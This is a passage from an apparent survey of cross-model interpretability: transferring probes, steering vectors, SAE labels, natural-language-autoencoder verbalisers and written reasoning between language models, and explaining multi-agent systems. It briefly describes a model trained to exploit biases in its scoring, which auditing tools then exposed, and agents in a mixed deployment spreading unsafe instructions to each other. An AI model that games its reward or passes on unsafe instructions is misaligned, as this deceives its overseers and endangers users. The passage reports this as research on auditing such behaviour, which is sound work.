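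As a probe, (1, 1) adds A's two coordinates, so (2, 1) scores 3. To give (6, 1) the same score, B's probe has to divide the first coordinate by 3 before adding, so the probe is (1/3, 1). Using (3, 1) instead would give the first coordinate far too much weight. A's probe gives (2, 1) and (1, 2) the same score, but (3, 1) would give their counterparts in B, (6, 1) and (3, 2), scores of 19 and 11.

In general, we need one map from A to B and another from B to A:

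$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}, \qquad h_A \approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}$$

If A's activation moves by $\delta$, its counterpart in B moves by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$. The offset cancels because it is the same before and after the move. A steering vector $\delta$ in A therefore becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in B, with no offset added.

A probe $w_A$ computes the score $w_A^\top h_A$. To use it in B, we replace $h_A$ with its estimate from B's activation:

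$$w_A^\top h_A \approx w_A^\top M_{B\to A}\,h_B + \text{constant} = (M_{B\to A}^\top\,w_A)^\top h_B + \text{constant}$$

The probe therefore goes through the transpose of the reverse map. The constant shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Chen and colleagues had already used both rules to move sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models in the same family.

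The two rules agree if the models' activations differ only by a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, and transposing that gives the original rotation again. The rules disagree when one model's activations are a stretched version of the other's.

### How much survives between families?

Sadeghi and Becker then transferred probes and steering vectors between all three models. They fitted each map between models by regression on 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia, without any information about truthfulness or sentiment, so a transferred direction can work only if the map already links the two models' versions of the concept. They compared the models at the last token of each text, which avoids most of the problems caused by different tokenizers.

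They measured success with two retention ratios:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\text{AUROC of transferred probe} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC of B's own probe} - 0.5}, \qquad \rho_{\text{steer}} = \frac{\text{effect of transferred vector}}{\text{effect of B's own vector}}$$

The steering vectors were the mean differences. The table gives both ratios as percentages. For example, if B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred probe has 0.90, subtracting 0.5 from each gives a probe ratio of 0.40/0.46, or 87%.

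| Transfer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

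This result is weaker than it looks. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as a ratio of at least 80% and weak sharing as a ratio below 50%. By these criteria, only one of the 12 cases (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) showed strong sharing for probes and weak sharing for steering. Two sentiment cases showed strong sharing for both, and the other nine were inconclusive. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so an oddity in one model would affect eight of them.

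The probe ratio also overstates how well the probes transfer, because AUROC can't rise above 1. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of its separation (the gap between the two classes, measured in standard deviations), its AUROC falls only to about 0.90, so it keeps 84% of its performance above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separation directly, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of it. This was still more than steering kept in nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness.

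A third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer to a question, gives clearer results. Steering towards "unknown" makes a model say "I don't know" more often. Across all six model pairs, transferred probes for this concept kept 82% to 92% of their separation. Transferred steering vectors had only 30% to 79% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector on questions where that model had been wrong and unsure.

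Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target's activations on new Wikipedia text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map trained on more varied text might transfer the steering vectors better, so these ratios don't show that the models differ by that much.

### What happens under the wrong rule?

To check that the choice of rule matters, Sadeghi and Becker transferred steering vectors by the probe rule and probes by the steering rule. Steering vectors did worse under the probe rule in all 12 cases. Gemma's truthfulness vector had 62% of the effect of Llama's own vector when transferred through the forward map, but under the probe rule it pushed Llama slightly the wrong way (−13%). Probes transferred into Gemma by the steering rule kept at most 17% of their performance, compared with at least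 86% under their own rule.

A study that used one rule for everything could therefore wrongly conclude that two models don't share a concept. A good probe may also steer poorly, even with the right map for steering. Sadeghi and Becker used the forward map to carry over directions at or near the source model's best probe. These directions had only 15% to 56% of the effect of the target's own mean difference for truthfulness, and 60% to 95% for sentiment.

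Two directions can have similar effects even when their cosine similarity is low. After transfer to Gemma, the sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, no closer than vectors made from randomly labelled reviews. They still had 72% and 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and that the transferred vectors have little component along them.

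### Transfer within a family, and its failures

Transfer should be easier between models of the same family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, a linear map plus an offset links their activations at suitable layers. They imagine one large space of features that all such models draw on. Each model compresses this space into fewer dimensions in its own way. If both activate the same features with the same strengths on every text, going from one model to the other only means undoing one compression and applying the other. (When the compression loses information, it can't be undone exactly, so they claim only an approximate link.)

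As evidence, they fitted a linear map between the decoder vectors of two public sparse autoencoders, one for Gemma 2 9B and one for Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices. This is weak evidence because they paired the latents by position, and there is no reason to expect latent 500 in one autoencoder to match latent 500 in the other. If each decoder vector has length 1, as is common, a map that always predicted zero would have an error of $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. A regression with 3,584 inputs would lower this to about 113 even if the two autoencoders were unrelated. The comparison with random matrices is fair only if their entries were on the same scale as those of the decoder vectors.

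Bello and colleagues trained a map on ten million tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors from the 2B model to the 9B model. When steered with a transferred vector for mentioning dogs, the 9B model continued an unrelated sentence by writing about a dog-catcher and fleas. They also trained a map directly from the 2B model's SAE latents to the 9B model's activations. For French, dogs and capital letters, steering with this map worked better than steering with a direction mapped between the two models' activations.

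They then steered the 9B model on multiple-choice questions, once with its own vectors and once with vectors from the 2B model. The two sets of scores were highly correlated and differed little on most tasks. But they would also agree if neither set of vectors had much effect, because the same model answered the same questions both times. Dividing the change from one vector by the change from the other, as the steering retention ratio does, would be a stricter test.

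Their formula for a transferred vector also adds the map's offset, which should cancel. Including the offset adds the same vector to every steering vector, whatever the concept, which could weaken a transfer or cause changes unrelated to the concept.

Other attempts have gone less well. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for linear maps in 2025 and mainly used a nonlinear network instead. Within the Gemma 2 family, Chen and colleagues could transfer the vectors for some languages, but those for others had hardly any effect after transfer. Using models from the same family therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee that a particular steering vector will work.

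### The Jacobian lens

Most of these experiments fit a map to activations and then check whether it preserves effects. Another approach compares the effects directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. For each word, the lens finds the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

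A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the activation at layer $\ell$ and the outputs are the final activations. The lens averages this table over many texts and token positions $p$, adding up the effects on the current and later positions $p'$:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \sum_{p' \ge p} \frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}, \qquad v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

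$L$ is the last layer, and $u_t$ is the output vector that the model uses to score word $t$. The result, $v_t$, is the word's lens vector.

Suppose activations have two numbers, the output vector for "dog" is (1, 2), and the average Jacobian is

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lens vector for "dog" is then (1, 2.5). If we push the activation at layer $\ell$ by (0, 1), the final activation changes by (0.5, 1). This raises the score for "dog" by 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, which is also the dot product of the push and the lens vector. Real layers aren't linear, so the calculation is only an approximation for small pushes, averaged over texts.

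In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) first checked that these vectors work within one model. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's lens vector halfway through the model's layers made that word the top prediction for 92% to 100% of words.

### Are the effects arranged alike?

They then compared 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They chose 1,456 words that are single tokens in all five tokenizers, so they could match lens vectors across models by word without aligning any text. For each model, they computed the cosine between the lens vectors of every pair of words. They compared these cosines across 207 pairs of models from different families, using a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated models. A high score means that words with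 similar lens vectors in one model also have similar lens vectors in the other.

| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| Lens vectors in late layers | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Late-layer lens vectors with randomised layers (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Late-layer lens vectors after removing the effect of word statistics | 0.72 |
| Late-layer lens vectors with shuffled words | 0.002 |

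Much of the similarity comes from the output vectors. Because layers only add to the residual stream, even a model with randomised layers passes the output vectors back almost unchanged. With learned layers, the score rises from 0.57 to 0.78. When Murphy and Brostow removed the part of each table that the output vectors could predict, the rest still had a CKA of 0.54 in late layers, so the agreement is unlikely to come only from which words have similar output vectors.

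Similarity increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off. Gemma-3 was less similar to the other families than they were to each other, with scores of 0.66 to 0.71.

### Does a rotation carry the effects?

Similar tables suggest that one rotation might turn one model's lens vectors into another's. For each of 56 transfers between model families, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, none of which shared a stem with the 6,000.

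Predicting the target word was an easy test. Halfway up the models, the rotated vector made it the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector. A harder test was whether the two vectors had similar side effects on other words. Pushing a model towards "rent", for example, should also raise "tenant" more than "walking". This similarity was measured as the rank correlation, across 2,499 other words, between the changes caused by the rotated vector and those caused by the model's own.

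| Map | Halfway up | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map between output vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation's correlations are 92% as high as those of the best linear map, though this doesn't mean its steering is 92% as strong. Rescaling each model's activations beforehand according to its own variances raised the rotation's correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, which closed most of the remaining gap. So the models' lens vectors seem to differ mainly by a rotation and some stretching along each model's own axes.

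Rotations also mapped vectors for words from language models into image classifiers not trained on text, but the mapped vectors had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors.

### Why is a rotation well defined?

One could object to comparing angles at all. As Elhage and colleagues argued, we can often multiply a model's internal vectors by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that read them. If that matrix could stretch the residual stream, the angles in each model would be arbitrary, and finding a rotation that links two models would mean little.

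Murphy and Brostow reply that the models they studied normalise the stream before each layer reads it. The most common method, RMSNorm, sets every vector to the same length:

$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream. Take the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and ignore the constant $\sqrt{d}$. Normalisation leaves the first two as they are and turns the third into (0.707, 0.707). If we triple the first coordinate before normalising, the first two results stay the same, but the third becomes (0.949, 0.316). To restore the original results, the layer's weights would need a linear map that leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. Such a map leaves every vector unchanged, so it can't move the third one back.

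Rotations avoid this problem because they don't change lengths. Murphy and Brostow prove that, with RMSNorm, the only changes that weights can absorb are rotations (including reflections) combined with uniform scaling. LayerNorm, a similar method that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows one further change, which doesn't affect the lens vectors. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve angles, so the angles between a model's lens vectors are determined by what the model computes.

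This argument applies to one model at a time. It makes comparing angles meaningful, but doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow prove that a rotation links two models' lens vectors if and only if the models respond to steering in the same proportions. They conjecture that this happens because models recover the same relations between concepts, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes, but leave testing this to future work.

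### From single words to broader behaviour

The main tests use single-token words and mostly models without instruction training. A concept such as truthfulness has no single word that a model should produce, so the lens results don't settle whether the concept has the same effect in two models.

In a smaller experiment, Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors for seven character traits between four instruction-trained models from different families. They used a rotation fitted on the activations for 6,000 words, excluding the trait names. The transferred vectors moved every trait the researchers could test in the right direction, with 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors (95% interval 38% to 78%). This is close to the average of 58% for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, and below their average of 75% for sentiment. The methods differ too much for an exact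 comparison, but both experiments suggest that steering vectors for broad behaviour often work in other model families but lose a substantial part of their strength. Jiralerspong and Bricken's transfer of sycophancy from Llama to Qwen also fits this, although they gave examples instead of a retention ratio.

### Do two models respond alike to their own vectors?

A successful transfer doesn't show that two models use a concept in the same way. Once a vector is in B, B's later layers determine what it does. If the map finds B's own direction for "rent", the transferred vector will have the same side effects as B's own vector, even if the side effects in A are quite different.

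Murphy and Brostow measured this difference too. They steered each of 17 models with its own lens vector for the same word and compared the side effects between model families. The rank correlations averaged 0.44 to 0.51, well above chance but well below the 0.72 to 0.78 between the side effects of a rotated vector and those of the receiving model's own vector. When they steered with each model's average activation for a word instead, the correlations were higher, at 0.62 to 0.68.

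Two models can each have a direction that reliably produces "rent", and a rotation can be used to find one direction from the other. Even so, the two directions can differ considerably in which other words they make more likely. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

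## Does an explanation written for one model hold for another?

Two models can share a feature and even respond alike when we steer with it, but a verbal description of the feature may fit only one of them. How we test an explanation depends on what it explains. A label such as "months of the year" describes a latent, so someone given only the label should be able to predict which texts activate that latent. A verbal reading describes a single activation, and we can test it by trying to rebuild the activation from the words. A model's written reasoning explains an answer, so it should help a reader or another model predict the model's answer. An explanation transfers if it passes the same test on a second model, ideally about as well as an explanation written for that model.

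### Testing a label on a second model

Suppose we have matched a latent in model A with one in model B, and a researcher who looked only at A has labelled its latent "months of the year". We collect 50 snippets of text that activate A's latent and 50 that activate B's. A judge who sees only the label picks out 45 of A's snippets and 35 of B's. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

These hit rates of 90% and 70% aren't enough to judge the label, because a judge given the label "some text" would pick all 50 snippets in both models. To measure false alarms, we add 50 snippets per model that don't activate the latent. If the judge wrongly picks 5 of them in each model, the average of the hit rate and the correct rejection rate is 90% for A and 80% for B. If the judge wrongly picks 35 of the 50 in B, the average for B is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

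Even 5 false alarms out of 50 may be too many, because most text doesn't activate any given latent. Suppose B's latent fires on 100 of 10,000 snippets. At the same error rates, the label matches 70 of those 100, but it also matches 990 of the 9,900 inactive snippets, so only about 7% of its matches are right. The inactive snippets should also include near misses, such as days of the week, the verb "may" and protest marches, since random text makes the test too easy.

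B's latent may be harder to label. We can check by writing a new label from B's own snippets and scoring it the same way. If the new label matches 36 of the 50, A's label is about as good as any. If a new label such as "months and protest marches" matches 46, A's label leaves out part of what B's latent responds to. We should also test A's label on a second SAE trained on A. If it fits that SAE no better than it fits B, the failure may come from differences between the SAEs rather than between the models. With only 50 active snippets per model, the measured gap is 20 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35.

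This test would take little work to run on many latents, because *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides an open-source pipeline that uses language models to write and score labels. The comparisons of matched latents described earlier mostly measured correlations and geometry instead. Crosscoders don't allow this test either, because a shared latent has a single strength for both models, so we can't score its label on each model separately. Even if a label scored well on both models, that wouldn't prove they had learned the same thing, because labels can score well even on models with random weights.

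### Labels written by a larger model

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing label transfer in *SAEVerbalizer*. They trained Gemma 3 27B to label a latent from its decoder vector alone. They added the vector to the model's activations at layer 16 while the model read a fixed prompt, and trained only the later layers. The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have labelled latents by summarising the texts that activate them most.

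They then used linear maps, fitted on unlabelled text, to carry decoder vectors from Gemma 3 1B and 4B into the 27B model. For comparison, they trained the 1B and 4B models to label their own latents. The table shows the percentage of new labels that a judge model rated as agreeing with Neuronpedia's. The strict sets contain only latents with especially reliable Neuronpedia labels. The SAE's training prioritises low-numbered latents.

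| Latents from | Labels written by | Ordinary set | Strict set | Strict set, low-numbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B model | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B model, through the map | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B model | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B model, through the map | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |

For the 4B model, the transferred vectors produced matching labels 81% to 88% as often as the model's own labelling did. For the 1B model they did slightly better, probably because the 27B model writes better labels, which makes up for what the map loses. Without training on labels, the 27B model agreed with Neuronpedia on at most 2.5% of its own latents, so these scores are well above what it could get by guessing.

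This shows that a decoder vector can keep much of its meaning when moved to a larger model of the same family. But Meng and colleagues didn't match latents between models, so they didn't check whether a label written for a latent in one model predicts when a latent in another fires. Agreement with a reference label is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Neuronpedia labeled one latent "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the 27B model labeled it "forever". The latent's strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever", so the new label may be better even if a judge says the two disagree.

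### Turning an activation into words and back

A label describes one latent, but an activation usually contains many features at once. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to describe a whole activation. Their natural language autoencoder works like this:

1. Take an activation $h$ from a middle or late layer of the target model and scale it to length 1.
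2. Give it to the verbaliser, a copy of the target model, by inserting it into a prompt in place of one token's embedding. The verbaliser writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. A learned linear map plus an offset turns its last activation into an estimate $\hat{h}$.
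4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Train the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the reason for this indirect test: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no right answer to compare a description with.

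Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both networks on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

The two networks could pass this test by using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. They also found some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to be about a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common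 endings, though it worked only about half the time.

Many details in the descriptions are false. One description of a text about Korean history mentioned a chronicle that the text never refers to. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced this rate with an extended version of the method, but found that long training can lower performance on some auditing tasks.

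Another problem is that a description may identify an activation without explaining it, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests. For example, "A rental contract, at the word March" might be enough to rebuild an activation without explaining anything the model had worked out about the contract.

### Can one model's verbaliser read another model?

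Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalisers transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they didn't study this carefully. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this more directly. It uses twelve fine-tuned models, produced by training each of four base models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The verbalisers had been trained only on the base models, but their descriptions still included the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

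This also answers the common objection that a verbaliser may just guess the surrounding text and rewrite it. The three versions of each base model read the same user message, but the descriptions differed between them. The text alone can't explain that difference, so the descriptions must contain some information about the particular model.

Fine-tuned versions of a model keep nearly the same internal coordinates, but reading a model from another family requires a map between the two models' coordinates. In an informal 2026 test, a forum user fitted a linear map from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. The user then mapped the decoder vectors of 45 Qwen SAE features into Gemma and had Gemma's verbaliser describe them. For comparison, Qwen's verbaliser described the original vectors.

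The score was the similarity between a feature's two descriptions, minus the average similarity between its Gemma description and Qwen's descriptions of the other features. A score of 0 would mean that nothing specific to the feature had transferred. The average was 0.16 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.21), and mixing each vector with an average Gemma activation raised it to 0.21. But a food-preparation feature in Qwen became a mushroom-preparation feature in Gemma, so a description can have the right topic and still be wrong.

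This result is preliminary. It covers one pair of models and a small set of hand-picked features, and it measures how similar the descriptions are, not how accurate they are. The forum's automated moderation also rejected one version of the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing.

A stricter test would give A's description to B's reconstructor and measure how well it rebuilds B's activation on the same text. Say the score is 0.5, compared with 0.7 for a description by B's own verbaliser. That looks like 71% transfer, but a plain summary of the text might already score 0.35. Above that baseline, A's description would provide only 0.15 of a possible 0.35, or 43%. (These scores are invented, but the baseline is close to what the Claude autoencoders reached after training on summaries alone.)

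Explanations also depend on which layer they are read from. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in how its answers were scored. Explanations from a verbaliser trained just below the middle of the model included the motive of exploiting the scoring, while those from one trained two thirds of the way up included specific biases but not the motive. If we read model A at one depth and model B at the other, we could mistake the effect of depth for a difference between the models.

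### Passing reasoning from one model to another

Written reasoning is easier to transfer because other models can read it directly. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one model's written reasoning about a problem to a second model, replacing the second model's own reasoning. They first had OpenAI's o4-mini remove any explicit statement of the answer, to keep the second model from just copying it.

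The study used five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of 100 problems. One set, from MedCalc-Bench, asks for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. The other asks for the instruction that connects several inputs with their outputs. The study measured accuracy (how often a model gives the right answer) and consistency (how often the models agree with each other).

Shared reasoning raised consistency from 25% to as much as 66% on the medical problems, and from 54% to 62% on the instruction problems. The table gives accuracy on the medical problems, in percent.

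| Reasoning from | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO-Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (left empty) | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 24 | 26 | 26 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| QwQ 32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |
| DAPO-Qwen 32B | 31 | 40 | 39 | 40 | 41 |

With GPT-OSS's reasoning, OpenThinker's accuracy rose from 24% to 44%, about the same as GPT-OSS's own. Bad reasoning transferred too: GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 43% to 24% when it received Nemotron's reasoning. The models also often agreed on the same wrong answer, even when the reasoning didn't state it. Reasoning can therefore make models agree more without making them more accurate. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model further by reinforcement learning, the five models that read its reasoning agreed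 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

The transfer may look stronger than it is. At least three of the five models come from the Qwen line, so they may respond to reasoning in similar ways. Removing the stated answer also leaves in the calculation that leads to it. If the reasoning ends with "divide 80 kg by 1.6 squared", any model that can do arithmetic will answer 31.25, whether or not the text reflects how the first model reached its answer.

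### Predicting a model from someone else's reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether a model's explanation helps to predict how that model will answer a different question. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a passage from Wikipedia and a question about it. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, and some of the questions had no answer in the passage.

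The models' step-by-step reasoning increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama, 22.3 for Qwen and 18.4 for Mistral. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points.

Hong and Roth then gave Llama's reasoning to GPT-5-mini and had it predict Qwen and Mistral. The average gain was 18.2 points, or 76% of the gain for Llama itself. But some models are easier to predict than others, so a fairer comparison is with the average gain from Qwen's and Mistral's own reasoning, which was 20.3 points. By that measure, Llama's reasoning was about 90% as useful as their own.

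### Does the reasoning describe the task or the model?

The main objection to all these tests of reasoning is that an explanation that helps predict every model may describe the task rather than the model that wrote it. In one Wikipedia example, the model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. With this information, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to give a founding date for the Eastern office. The same information would help predict any model that reads the passage carefully. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

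Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more evidence for the part specific to the model. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement of a similar case that differed in at most two details. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

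$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The 18 models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11% to 37%. The researchers then replaced the explanations from the three strongest models in each family with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer.

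| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was better in every family, and the 95% intervals for the differences all exclude zero. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, close to the 90% from the Wikipedia questions. The table therefore supports both sides, because these explanations do contain information specific to a model, but most of their usefulness doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

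Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. A small advantage doesn't require introspection, because a model that tends to give a patient's age too much weight may also tend to mention age when it explains itself. Either way, the explanation would help predict the model's behavior.

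Other models' explanations may work so well because the models decide alike. Suppose A and B give the same answer to 90 of 100 follow-up questions, and A's explanation tells us exactly how A decides. We would then predict A correctly 100 times and B 90 times. The explanation would appear to transfer 90% of the time even though it is entirely about A. To test whether an explanation describes A or only the task, researchers could score predictions only on the 10 questions where the models disagree. An explanation that describes only the task should predict A's answers to these no better than B's.

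Two models can also give the same explanation and both be wrong. In one of Mayne and colleagues' moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men unless it swerves and kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma. The two explanations alone would have suggested a shared principle, but the swap showed that neither model was following it.

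## How can a system whose agents run on different models be explained?

An agent is a language model set up to take actions, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. When agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so we need to explain how each agent's message changes what the next agent does, as well as explaining each agent separately. In a mixed-model system, where the agents don't all run on the same base model, this means tracing causes from one model to another.

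In an invented example, an online shop uses two agents. Agent A summarises customers' complaints. Agent B, which runs on a different base model, reads each summary and decides whether to pay a refund. A customer complains about a broken kettle, A's summary includes the phrase "the customer is furious", and B pays the refund. Did B pay because the customer was angry?

### Following a cause through the message

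Only text passes from A to B (a few experimental systems pass activations instead). B splits the summary into its own tokens and computes its own activations from them. If anger led to the refund, the simplest account has four steps:

1. The complaint activated an anger feature in A.
2. That feature made A write "the customer is furious".
3. The phrase activated an anger feature in B.
4. B's anger feature made B more likely to pay.

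Even if the two anger features correspond perfectly, the only connection between them is the message. This lets us calculate the effect of A's feature on refunds from separate measurements of A and B:

$$P(\text{refund} \mid a) = \sum_m P(m \mid a)\,P(\text{refund} \mid m)$$

Here $a$ is the level we set for A's anger feature, and the sum runs over every message $m$ that A might write. Suppose A includes the angry phrase in 90% of its summaries when we strengthen the feature and in 20% when we weaken it. B pays the refund 80% of the time when it sees the phrase and 40% when it doesn't. The refund rate is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% with the strong feature, and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48% with the weak one. The difference of 28 points is the change in how often A writes the phrase (0.7) times the effect of the phrase on B (40 points).

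This calculation partly answers an argument by Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, that explanations of a system's parts don't add up to an explanation of the whole. One of their reasons is that the explanations come in different forms, such as highlighted words from one tool and a list of actions from another, with no obvious way to combine them. In the shop, we can combine the links because we can express each one as a change in a probability. Their other reasons are harder to answer. An early mistake may cause a visible failure only several steps later, and a busy system handles many requests at once. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these problems make an explanation fail in practice.

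The calculation also assumes that A's feature changes nothing else in the summary that B responds to, and that A affects B only through the summary. Real agents often affect each other in other ways. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth et al., 2026) describes Agents of Chaos, a deployment of six agents that ran on various base models, including Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents used chat and email, and kept their memories in editable text files. Unsafe instructions spread from agent to agent. An explanation of a system like this has to treat the message as including every file and tool result through which one agent can affect another.

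### Which links do shared features help with?

If A and B have corresponding anger features, we can use the same words to describe what both agents detect. We may also be able to reuse probes, since the ones Sadeghi and Becker moved between model families still worked well. An overseer with a probe for anger in A could then check for anger in B with little extra work.

Shared features don't show what the message leaves out. A might represent that this is the customer's fifth refund request this month but not mention it in the summary. A probe of A would find that fact, even though it can't have influenced B.

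They also don't show how B reads the message. Suppose A summarises a furious complaint by writing that the customer is "somewhat disappointed". Both models have an anger feature, but A's may be active as it writes this while B's stays inactive, because B takes the mild wording literally.

Models can also attach different meanings to the same word. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play poker and rate their opponents. The models came to agree on which opponents were aggressive but continued to disagree about which were tolerant of risk, even though they had seen similar play. If one of these models described a customer as "risk-tolerant" in a message to another, the second might well interpret the term differently.

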